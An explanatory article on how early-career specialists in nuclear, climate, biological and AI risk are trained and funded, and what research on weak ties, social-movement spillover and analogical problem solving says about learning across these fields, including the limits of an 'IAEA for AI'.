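# How young specialists in nuclear, climate, biological and AI risk learn from one another

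## What are the four fields, and how do young people enter them?

Nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence (AI) could each kill a large part of humanity and, in the worst cases, end it. Each danger has its own field, made up of the people who work on it, the organisations that employ them and their funders. The fields mostly train newcomers separately. A physicist learning to verify warheads and an engineer learning to test language models may never meet, though both work on disasters that have never happened at full scale. Since about 2014, a few networks and fellowships have tried to bring these newcomers together through cross-field exchange, meaning any arrangement in which people working on one risk learn from people working on another.

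### The label "existential risk"

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could seriously harm people across the world, whether or not humanity could recover.

Many people use "existential" more loosely. In *How to save the world*, a policy handbook from the New European Voices on Existential Risk network, Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues apply the word to risks that endanger humanity, whether or not they could cause extinction, a definition that covers all four dangers. They also doubt that anyone could draw a stricter line in practice, since nobody can predict exactly how bad a catastrophe would get.

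Others care a great deal about where the line is drawn. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an event killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would mean extinction. Anyone who agrees will want to spend first on dangers that could kill everyone. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans, across every environment they inhabit, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Nuclear war and climate change would do this only on pessimistic assumptions. Kinninmont and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that a war between Russia and the United States, and the famine that followed, could kill 5 billion people, which would leave roughly 3 billion alive.

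Some nuclear specialists accept the label anyway because of what might follow a war. Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear grantmaking at the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, argues that even a war that did not directly threaten extinction could push leaders towards mass surveillance, hasty reliance on AI or biological weapons (reported in Toma, 2022, *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*). Another motive is that the label may attract money. An opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, ranks nuclear weapons with climate change and pandemics as "existential threats to life as we know it" and then complains that grant makers neglect them.

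The case for resisting the label is that it can make the work it is meant to promote seem less important. A climate scientist who adopts the strict definition accepts that their work will be judged on the small chance of human extinction, when most of the harm from warming (drought, displacement, lost harvests) falls far short of that and has already begun. The same applies to a nuclear analyst whose daily worry is a single warhead hitting a city.

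In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* tried to measure dangers like these on one scale. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commissioners modelled a best and a worst plausible future up to 2100 and treated the difference as the loss that policy could still prevent. In *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, Dockrill (2026) reports that 15 of the 17 threats exceeded 1 billion DALYs each, roughly the loss from two COVID-19 pandemics. Obesity was the highest, at 23.1 billion. The 15 also include climate change, naturally occurring pandemics, smoking, air pollution and low educational attainment.

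The commission placed two threats with "extinction potential" above those 15: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including AI used to create bioweapons. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too improbable this century. Biological threats therefore appear in both tiers, with natural outbreaks in the lower and AI-designed weapons in the upper.

The single scale doesn't work for human extinction, though, because there is no historical record to model, so the commission relied on forecasts instead. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces them to a 2022 tournament with 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at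 the AI company Anthropic, put it at more than 10% in the next decade alone. Because these estimates differ so widely, the ranking is rather poor evidence of how likely any of these risks is to end humanity, though it is decent evidence that a large panel puts nuclear war and AI in a different class from climate change.

### Four fields and their first jobs

The nuclear field is the oldest. Its main employers on the policy side are think tanks and university centres such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Harvard's Belfer Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The field is small, and these three organisations together assembled a task force of former senior officials on proliferation (NTI 2026). Employers want people who know deterrence theory, treaty texts and the workings of a particular government. A common first job is a fellowship such as the Herbert Scoville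 Jr. Peace Fellowship, which places recent graduates in Washington policy organisations, and foundations pay for much of this. The technical side recruits scientists. NJIT's *Consortium for Nuclear Forensics*, a notice of US government research funding, lists radiochemistry, shock physics, radiation detection and seismology among the disciplines sought. These scientists often start at a national laboratory, at public expense. In December 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, renewed a grant of $25 million over five years to nine universities and six national laboratories (NNSA 2025).

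Climate is by far the largest of the four fields, because whole industries now depend on it. Its institutions include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, energy and environment ministries, university departments and campaign groups. It employs atmospheric scientists, engineers, economists, lawyers and organisers. A graduate may start as a research assistant, a junior civil servant, a campaigner or an analyst at an energy company, and may never think of the job as work on existential risk. Governments and companies provide most of the funding, but philanthropy is also generous compared with what it gives to nuclear work. For example, Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the MacArthur Foundation gave $458.7 million to 138 climate organisations and $130.2 million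 to 94 nuclear ones.

The biological field has the least clear boundaries, since most of the people who would stop a pandemic work in ordinary public health. The main employers are the World Health Organization and national health agencies. A much smaller group works on the deliberate or accidental release of pathogens, in roles connected to the Biological Weapons Convention or in think tanks' health-security programmes. The useful skills are microbiology, epidemiology and laboratory safety, and first jobs are mostly in laboratories, health agencies or ministries. Health and defence budgets fund the field. Little private money goes specifically to catastrophic biological risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown of grants by the existential-risk funder Survival and Flourishing Fund, puts biology at about 7% of roughly $34 million and AI at about 86%.

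AI safety is the youngest of the four fields. Its people work in the safety teams of AI companies, in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and in non-profit research groups. The most useful skills are machine-learning research and engineering, though lawyers and policy analysts also work on governance. Newcomers typically take a course or a mentored fellowship of a few months, then look for a research or policy post. The companies pay their own staff, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for most of the rest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles the main funders. Longview Philanthropy dates from 2018 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest, and its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

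The table compares the four fields. Its nuclear and AI figures come close to total private funding, but the climate and biological figures each cover only one funder.

| Field | Main international agreement | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About $47 million a year before 2021 (Toma) |
| Climate | Paris Agreement, 2015 | $458.7 million from MacArthur's climate programme alone (Inside Philanthropy) |
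| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About $2.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 |
| AI | No worldwide treaty | About $566 million in 2025, and $1.85 billion expected in 2026 (sum of Manifund's entries) |

The AI funding totals are rough. They count some money twice, when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's share, which makes up most of both totals, also includes some grants for other catastrophic risks.

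### Why there are four talent pipelines

A talent pipeline is how a field recruits people, trains them, places them in jobs and retains them. All four stages need funding. Carnegie Corporation of New York is a foundation, separate from the think tank with a similar name. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists $300,000 for Dartmouth College to train new scholars in modelling the effects of nuclear weapons and $320,000 for the Scoville Fellowship, which mostly supports placement. Retention is harder to support with grants like these, because fellows need a second job when their year ends, and that job depends on whether somebody is funding think tanks.

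University degrees separate people first. Someone with a doctorate in radiochemistry can't easily move into pandemic modelling, and neither radiochemists nor pandemic modellers learned to train a neural network. Security clearances then restrict entry to part of nuclear and biodefence work. Jobs inside the US weapons laboratories generally require a clearance, which in practice means American citizenship and a long wait. People who hold one can't discuss much of their work with people who don't.

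Funders have usually organised themselves by danger as well, so a nuclear programme pays for nuclear fellows. Conferences follow the same divisions as funders. Ploughshares' *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from a foundation focused on nuclear weapons, lists a summit on nuclear philanthropy, a reunion of Stanton nuclear fellows and a meeting on the diplomacy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between October and December. It also lists a few general gatherings, such as the Aspen Security Forum. Each treaty has its own review meetings, legal vocabulary and diplomats, which a newcomer can spend years learning, so the fields can stay apart without anyone having decided that they should.

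### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear work

A pipeline that depends on a few funders can lose a large part of its support in one decision. This had happened to the nuclear field before. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* reports that the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew in the 2000s, and that many organisations then turned to government money, which later shrank too. The MacArthur Foundation, which had run a peace and security programme since 1984, stayed, and in 2015 it made nuclear risk one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a fixed end.

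According to *Nuclear Challenges*, the MacArthur Foundation put $100 million between 2015 and 2020 toward ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles. ORS Impact, which the foundation hired to evaluate the work, credited grantees with developing credible policy proposals and helping keep channels open between governments. But the evaluators saw no clear path from these achievements to the foundation's targets, which included a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur published the assessment in February 2021 and emailed grantees the same month to say that it would leave the field.

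John Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that nobody he knew in the field had expected MacArthur's exit. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association objected to the foundation's targets, saying that governments and experts have been trying to end production of this material since the 1960s, so the targets were almost impossible to meet in five or ten years. His complaint seems fair, although MacArthur had chosen the targets itself. The foundation's president, John Palfrey, defended the exit on other grounds, saying that a foundation that never ends programmes can't take on new causes or grantees.

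To ease the effects of its withdrawal from the nuclear field, MacArthur ran a final $30 million programme, which it called a capstone, over 2021–2023. Part of the money kept a limited number of key organisations going. The rest paid for helping under-represented people enter the field, for a research network to challenge deterrence theory, and for work on nuclear power and climate change together. MacArthur provided the New European Voices network's first two years of funding. According to Inside Philanthropy, the nuclear programme closed in 2023.

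By Toma's figures, MacArthur had been giving the field about $15 million a year, out of roughly $47 million from all private sources. Longview was expected to start giving $10 million a year, which left a gap of about $5 million from 2024. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimated the gap at more than $7 million. Toma thought such sums understated the damage, because several organisations had few other large funders, and predicted with "very high confidence" a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

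The main organised response came four years after the announcement. *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) says that support for "next-generation expertise" had dwindled and pledges up to $10.2 million from a group that includes Longview, Founders Pledge and the peace foundation PAX sapiens. Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private funder of nuclear security, promised up to $4 million of that over two years. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, of which the consortium funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the round met about 8% of that demand. A second call followed in spring 2026, with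 the Global Challenges Foundation of Sweden as a new partner. On these figures, the consortium has replaced only part of the lost funding, and mostly with project grants, whereas MacArthur had often given flexible money over several years.

Over the same period, funding for AI safety grew. Manifund's 2025 total is about twelve times what all private donors gave to nuclear work in a year before MacArthur left. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, while Carnegie has given about $180 million to nuclear security since 1983. This difference directly affects people starting their careers. Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today's Nuclear Risks* describes the nuclear consortium's second call, which offered established institutions between $50,000 and $1 million for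 a project. By contrast, Manifund lists a Coefficient scheme that offers founders of new AI safety organisations $200,000 to $2 million before they have properly started.

The United States spends some $63.4 billion a year on its nuclear forces, in Toma's account, so a young physicist willing to work inside the system has plenty of possible employers. Jobs are scarce outside it, for people who want to question what the government does with the weapons. AI safety depends on money from the AI industry. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough for $37 billion a year at a 10% payout. Much of that wealth is tied to the value of the companies whose products the field exists to scrutinise.

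## When can one field learn from another, and when does the comparison mislead?

Keeping the four fields apart does harm only if people in one know something that people in another could use. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, runs a network called *New European Voices on Existential Risk*. The network's project page describes a nuclear field that has been shrinking and whose thinking often belongs to the last century. The think tank hopes to refresh the field through contact with people who work on climate, biology and AI. A fair amount of research in sociology supports that hope, but research in psychology is much less encouraging.

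### Weak ties and brokers

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1973) argued that the closer two people are, the more of their other contacts they share. Close friends therefore tend to hear the same news from the same people. Acquaintances move in different circles, so a link between two circles is usually a weak tie. Granovetter (1983) called such a link "a crucial bridge between the two densely knit clumps of close friends".

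Granovetter's evidence for the strength of weak ties came from a sample of job changers from a Boston suburb. *Strong results from weak ties* (Sullivan, 2019) reports that 56% had found work through a personal contact, and 84% of those saw the contact only occasionally or rarely. The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people have many more acquaintances than close friends. Acquaintances could supply most of the leads even if each one were less useful than a friend. Science News' *Looking for a job?* mentions a 2017 analysis of 6 million Facebook users as one challenge to the theory.

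A later study of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, largely avoids the problem because the site had experimented with the new contacts it suggested. Some users got more suggestions that led to weak ties and others got more that led to strong ones, and researchers then compared their job moves. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, the results supported Granovetter, but the most useful ties were only moderately weak, between people with about 10 acquaintances in common. So it probably helps if people from different fields already have some links. However, explaining how to verify the dismantling of a warhead takes longer than passing on a job lead, which anyone can do in a sentence.

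In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), Ronald Burt, another sociologist, tested whether such links also go with better ideas. He calls a gap between groups that rarely talk a structural hole, and a person whose contacts reach across it a broker. Burt studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. In a web survey, he asked them what one thing they would change to improve the supply chain, and with whom they discussed such matters. They proposed 455 ideas. Two senior managers, each running one of the company's largest business units, scored the ideas from 1 to 5 without seeing who had proposed them.

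Burt needed a number for how closed a manager's network was, and he called it constraint. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of manager $i$'s networking time that goes to contact $j$. The constraint from that contact is

$$c_{ij} = \Big(p_{ij} + \sum_{q} p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\Big)^2$$

where the sum runs over the manager's other contacts $q$ and captures time that reaches $j$ indirectly. The manager's total is the sum over all contacts, which Burt then rescaled so that the most closed networks score 100. Take a manager who divides time equally among four people who never talk to one another. The total before rescaling is $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.25$. If the four all talk to one another equally, it rises to about 0.77, because the manager is now likely to hear much the same thing four times.

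Managers in the most open third of networks had an average score of 2.4 for their ideas, compared with 1.5 in the most closed third. Both judges dismissed 43% of the ideas from closed networks and 14% of those from open ones. Executives also scored higher than junior managers, but that difference disappeared once Burt took their networks into account.

Burt acknowledges that this is a correlation. Able managers may simply attract more varied contacts. His full statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the scores reflected two bosses' opinions of ideas that nobody had tried out. The gaps were also small compared with those between the four fields, because everyone in the study worked for the same employer on the same supply chain.

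Managers mostly discussed their ideas with people they already talked to, and 74% of the colleagues they named for this were among the three most central people in their own networks. So a good idea could easily stop with the broker's friends, and the company stayed fragmented even though it paid and promoted brokers better. Burt's later research, described in Chicago Booth's *Neighbor Networks*, casts doubt on whether information alone explains brokers' advantage. If it did, people would gain just by knowing a well-connected colleague. The gain seems to come from dealing with different groups oneself and learning to think in more than one way, which a fellowship can't really provide through a newsletter or a single guest lecture.

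Burt also lists four things a broker can do, from easiest to hardest: make each group aware of the other's interests and problems, carry a working practice from one group to the other, draw an analogy between groups that seem to have nothing in common, and combine elements of both into something new. A weekend workshop can plausibly achieve the first, but claims for cross-field exchange usually concern the harder ones.

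### What social movements borrow

Political movements offer a closer comparison, since their members also work for a cause. *Social Movement Spillover* (Meyer and Whittier, 1994) examines how the women's movement changed the American peace movement of the 1980s, much of which campaigned against nuclear weapons. Peace activists adopted feminist tactics, ways of framing issues and forms of organisation such as the collective, and drew leaders from the women's movement.

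*Spillover Through Shared Agendas* (Ring-Ramirez and Earl, 2021) describes four routes that Meyer and Whittier identified by which one movement influenced another. Some people belonged to both movements, and coalitions brought organisations together. The movements also shared a community, with its own art and culture, in which like-minded views could spread. One movement could also change the political conditions in which the other operated. Ring-Ramirez and Earl cite a later case in which young people active in both gay rights and immigration reform brought the practice of "coming out" to the campaign of young undocumented immigrants, who began declaring their legal status in public.

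Ring-Ramirez and Earl make the serious criticism that nearly all the studies in this literature are of movements that researchers already expected to influence each other. The studies are therefore good evidence of how borrowing happens but poor evidence of how often it happens.

Two organisations may use the same tactic because one learned it from the other, or because they were similar to begin with. Wang and Soule (2012), in *Social Movement Organizational Collaboration*, tried to separate these explanations using records of American protests from 1960 to 1995. They found that tactics spread through collaboration, even after adjusting for similarity between partners and for some groups being more likely than others to collaborate. Groups with a wider range of tactics picked up more new ones, up to a point, and tactics passed more easily between partners whose methods already overlapped.

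*Tactical Innovation in Protest* (Wang, 2013) analyzed more than 23,000 protest events from the same period. Events spanning dissimilar movements tended to combine existing tactics in new ways, while wholly new tactics were more likely at events staged by more isolated movements. If that holds for risk research, exchange between the fields should produce useful recombinations, and some separation may be worth keeping.

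The organisations in these studies had planned and staged protests together, which involves much more than attending the same seminar. A mixed cohort (fellows admitted together who work on different risks) is closer to the setting Wang and Soule studied if its members have to produce something together.

### People rarely notice a useful comparison

People often fail to use the right knowledge even when it is available. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how to treat a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Fewer than 10% of students found this unaided.

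Before seeing the puzzle, some students had read a story whose solution has the same structure. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on every road. The general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together.

In one experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, took a short break, and then tried the medical puzzle. Experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 (92%) solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 (20%) solved it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the connection without a hint. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap.

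Gick and Holyoak then made the task easier by dropping the irrelevant stories. Of the students who read the fortress story, 43% solved the puzzle before any hint, and 76% had solved it after one. Students did equally well whether they read the story before seeing the puzzle or after starting work on it, so already working on the puzzle did not help them recognise its solution in the story.

These were small groups of undergraduates, but the pattern has held up. Pedone (2001) reports that in the early experiments about 10% of participants succeeded with no story, about 30% with one, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and again found that students with a hint did significantly better. Transfer is harder between distant subjects, which matters for fields as dissimilar as pandemic surveillance and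 warhead verification. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices in statistics or programming often use one example to solve another, but much less often when the two come from different domains and look dissimilar.

This implies that putting a nuclear analyst, a virologist and a machine-learning engineer in one room, and trusting them to notice what they have in common, will mostly fail. Encouragingly, the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiment needed little help. They were told only that a story might be useful, not which one or how. A facilitator could do as much by asking, "Does anything we heard this morning bear on this problem?" But Gick and Holyoak had written a story that they knew fitted the puzzle. In a real fellowship, somebody who knows both fields fairly well has to find the matching cases.

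The same experiments show how a comparison can mislead. Students who read the fortress story offered fewer alternative solutions, an average of 1.17 each compared with 2.12 without it. Of those who read it, 2% suggested protecting the healthy tissue directly, compared with 28% of the students who had no story. In another experiment, students first proposed their own plans for the general. Among those who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 42% later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the rest. That treatment wouldn't work, since the rays would still affect healthy tissue and tumour equally. The analogy led some students to suggest it anyway, though they may not have believed in it, because they had been invited to give every idea.

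### What exchange costs

Someone who divides six months among four risks learns less about each than someone who spends six months on one. This matters most at the start of a career, when a person has little expertise to offer specialists in other fields. A first-year fellow may pick up another field's slogans without learning how its specialists argue about them, and will usually hear about the successes before the failures. Employers also notice the lack of depth, and a nuclear think tank that wants a deterrence specialist may not care that an applicant has also read about gene synthesis.

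Exchanges meant to share knowledge between fields can also lead people to switch fields. The preprint *Who Mobilizes When Others Protest?* argues that protest for one cause can either spur activism for another or draw potential activists away from it. Similarly, a mixed programme might well draw nuclear specialists into AI safety, which has far more money than nuclear policy.

Military secrecy limits what nuclear specialists can share with other fields. American law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Safeguards procedures, treaty history and much of deterrence theory are public. But governments have kept many details of accidents and false alarms secret for decades, so outsiders who study nuclear safety are learning from an incomplete record.

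Biology poses a different problem because true, unclassified information may help an attacker. Specialists call this an information hazard. In 2011 two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, and an American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. It dropped the request in 2012 after seeing revised papers. That reversal suggests that even experts who have read the manuscripts find it hard to decide what is safe to publish. The difficulty is greatest between biology and AI. An engineer who wants to test whether a language model would help someone make a pathogen needs to know which steps are hard, but a responsible biologist won't share those details with a room of new fellows. They can still discuss how to review a dangerous experiment, who should have the power to stop it, and how to keep test questions private.

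### "An International Atomic Energy Agency for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI systems. The comparison is appealing because the agency exists and does a difficult job. Governments founded it in 1957, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs.

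Nuclear inspection works much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors then weigh and measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs from surfaces. They compare the results with the declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy would matter.

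An AI agency would mainly inspect the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models, and the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are most of what anyone needs to run a copy.

| What inspectors need | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Production takes large, expensive plants | Few factories make the best chips, but in very large numbers | Copying costs almost nothing |
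| A meaningful count | Kilograms | Units, though their significance changes | None, since nobody can count hidden copies |
| Physical traces | Radiation and chemical residue | Heat and power use at large sites, little from a single chip | A file that fits on portable drives |

AI model weights meet none of the criteria in the table. Once someone steals a model's weights or a company publishes them, no inspector can establish where all the copies are.

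AI chips are more comparable to nuclear material, especially before they are sold. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. A large data centre is also hard to hide. But a limit on chips would need constant revision, because better software keeps reducing how many a given ability needs, while physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Most reactors use fuel below 5% uranium-235 and weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can infer a good deal about the country's intentions from a sample. They can't infer the use of AI chips by counting them, because the same chips can run a weather forecast or help design a pathogen.

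Governments are also the main actors in the nuclear system. Companies run many reactors, but the state signs the safeguards agreement and answers for what inspectors find. Private companies build the most advanced AI, often with data centres in several countries. This difference comes from current law more than from the technology, so critics who consider it fatal to the comparison overstate it. A government that licenses reactors could license data centres as well.

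Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspection in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. It's unclear what a country would give up in an AI version of this bargain, because nobody can separate peaceful AI from dangerous AI as cleanly as a reactor from a warhead. Access to chips might be the reward for accepting inspection, if the countries that control the supply agreed to withhold chips from any country that refused.

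Supporters of the comparison tend to overlook that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers to accept inspection, since its aim was to stop weapons from spreading. A faithful copy for AI would exempt the countries that lead in the field. This might still slow the spread of dangerous abilities to others, but it would not reduce the risk that a leading developer loses control of its own system.

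Parts of the nuclear comparison still apply to AI. Inspectors could monitor chip factories and very large data centres, and supplier countries could coordinate their export rules, as they do for nuclear goods through the informal Nuclear Suppliers Group. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency missed a secret Iraqi enrichment programme because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that adopt it. A new AI agency could likewise start with limited powers, so long as its founders gave it a way to acquire more.

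### The case for nuclear expertise in AI, and the case against

In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Andrew Jones (2025) of the European Leadership Network argues that nuclear specialists know how to manage escalation, build norms between rivals and design institutions for technologies with both civilian and military uses. His practical suggestions are modest and sensible. Nuclear experts could help AI companies improve the parts of their safety policies that deal with nuclear risks, and could invite company staff to the unofficial diplomatic meetings where rival countries test ideas.

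Jones concedes that AI lacks state control and reliable verification tools and is harder to contain, but he argues that this is a reason for nuclear experts to lead. That doesn't really follow, because if verification is what's missing, the people to lead may be chip designers and computer scientists, with nuclear inspectors advising on how a cheating government behaves. Jones also credits global governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons, but fear of retaliation and luck could explain much of that record.

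His case is stronger where the two dangers overlap, because no analogy is needed there. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a nuclear crisis, and anyone studying that needs to understand both subjects. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, met in Rome to adopt a declaration on AI and nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) warns that efforts to govern these risks are struggling to keep up with the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes an 18-month project that brought experts together to discuss AI's effects on nuclear, biological, cyber and military affairs, and looked for lessons from other technologies.

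The same project supplies one of the better arguments against a single agency. The Federation of American Scientists describes AI as a general-purpose capability that already affects all of these areas, changing the speed and scale of existing risks. The IAEA's inspectors track a few materials through a limited number of facilities. A body responsible for AI in laboratories, armies and computer networks would have no comparably small set of things to track, and several bodies with different expertise might do better. The nuclear experience seems more useful for negotiating and running an inspection system than for deciding what inspectors should measure.

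### Checks for a borrowed lesson

Borrowers usually have to change what they borrow. *The Dimensions of Diffusion*, on how protest spreads, stresses that activists adapt tactics to a new setting and seldom transplant them whole. Anyone bringing a lesson from one risk to another could ask:

- Did it work in the original field, and what else might explain the result?
- Which conditions did it depend on? Check each one separately, as with chips and weights above.
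- Does it address the same danger? A system for stopping the spread of a technology may do little about accidents among those who already have it.
- What would a specialist from each field say is wrong with the comparison?
- Which solutions did people have in mind before they heard it? Writing these down first makes it harder for the analogy to crowd them out.
- Is some of the evidence secret or too dangerous to share, and could the missing part change the answer?

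## How do policy networks link young specialists from all four fields?

A newcomer needs to know somebody in another field to properly test a lesson borrowed from it, but most people at the start of their careers don't. A policy network introduces them without taking much of their time. Members keep their jobs, meet online about once a month and write recommendations for governments. Two London think tanks have run such networks since the early 2020s. The European Leadership Network recruited people from all four fields, while BASIC, which is concerned mainly with nuclear risks, recruited nuclear specialists and asked them to study other dangers.

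### New European Voices on Existential Risk

The European Leadership Network, a think tank, started New European Voices on Existential Risk (NEVER) in response to a shrinking nuclear field. It wanted to attract new people to nuclear issues, help them build careers and keep them interested. It also wanted people who work on climate, biology or AI to learn enough about nuclear weapons to include them in their own thinking. Sir Adam Thomson, a former director of the network and former British ambassador to NATO, had the idea and coined the acronym. The MacArthur Foundation, which was then leaving the nuclear field, funded it for two years.

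The European Leadership Network first planned for 30 members under 30 who came from Europe or lived there, but it ended up with 39, from as far apart as Brazil and China. In an essay accompanying the announcement, Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, urged scientists to gain influence through campaign groups, journalism and well-known public figures. Applicants sent a CV and explained in a few hundred words why the subject interested them and what they would bring. Membership was honorary, unpaid and free.

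Each monthly online meeting usually covered one risk. According to the European Leadership Network, one of its researchers spoke at the August 2023 meeting on AI about how AI relates to the nuclear policies of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Two members then described their work on AI at the Inter-Parliamentary Union and NATO's Science and Technology Organisation. Other meetings covered climate politics and biological threats. Such seminars are a good way to learn what specialists in another field worry about, but a weaker way to pass on a method, because people rarely notice a useful comparison unless somebody prompts them, as Gick and Holyoak found with students.

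The European Leadership Network's mentoring programme prompted young specialists to discuss what their fields could learn from one another. According to the think tank's *Impact case study*, 25 people from NEVER and from its older network of young security specialists met six senior mentors online every month for six months in 2024. Each group combined shared interests with different backgrounds. Topics included what each area of existential risk could learn from the others, influencing governments, planning a career and coping with burnout (lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work). The mentors were senior members and fellows of the think tank, including Stefanie Babst, a former NATO official, and Air Marshal Sir Graham Stacey. A young biologist could learn from them how a defence ministry makes decisions, but would have to rely mostly on the other young participants for any exchange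 across fields.

Members also wrote commentaries and recorded a podcast, *Ok, Doomer!*, with episodes on each of the four risks. Some commentaries mixed fields. Five members wrote one together on emerging technologies, and Eva Siegmann considered deterrence, a mainly nuclear idea, as a response to biological threats. Wang and Soule found that protest groups pick up new tactics through collaboration, and joint writing is closer to that than a seminar is.

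### The argument of the handbook

The network's main product was its policy handbook, *How to save the world*, which the think tank published on 4 March 2025. Jane Kinninmont, its policy and impact director, was the lead author, and eight members contributed. Kinninmont and colleagues describe the project's approach as getting people who work on different risks to learn from each other's experience of leading change "despite fatigue and fatalism".

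The argument starts from how the risks interact. Five members each wrote about one area and its effects on the others, and a diagram shows these links together. The table lists a selection of them.

| Source of the danger | Risk it could worsen | How |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Climate | Smoke and dust block sunlight and cool most of the globe |
| Nuclear war | Biological | Radiation weakens survivors' immune systems |
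| Climate change | Nuclear | Floods and heat disrupt weapons bases, and states that turn to nuclear energy may hide weapons programmes behind it |
| Climate change | Biological | Disease-carrying insects move north, and thawing permafrost releases old pathogens, as with anthrax in Siberia in 2016 |
| Biological attack | Nuclear | A nuclear-armed state retaliates with nuclear weapons |
| AI | Nuclear | A system wrongly reports an incoming attack |
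| AI | Biological | A model helps somebody learn to build a pathogen |
| AI | Climate | Governments put energy for AI ahead of their emissions targets |

Some links reduce danger, such as AI that helps develop vaccines. The evidence for the links varies widely. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment had already studied how extreme weather and rising seas could affect American nuclear bases. For AI's effect on the climate, the handbook relies on a 2019 estimate that training one large language model emitted about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That estimate is far too old to indicate what current data centres emit. The diagram also doesn't show how strong each link is, so a climate analyst can't tell which links should change their work.

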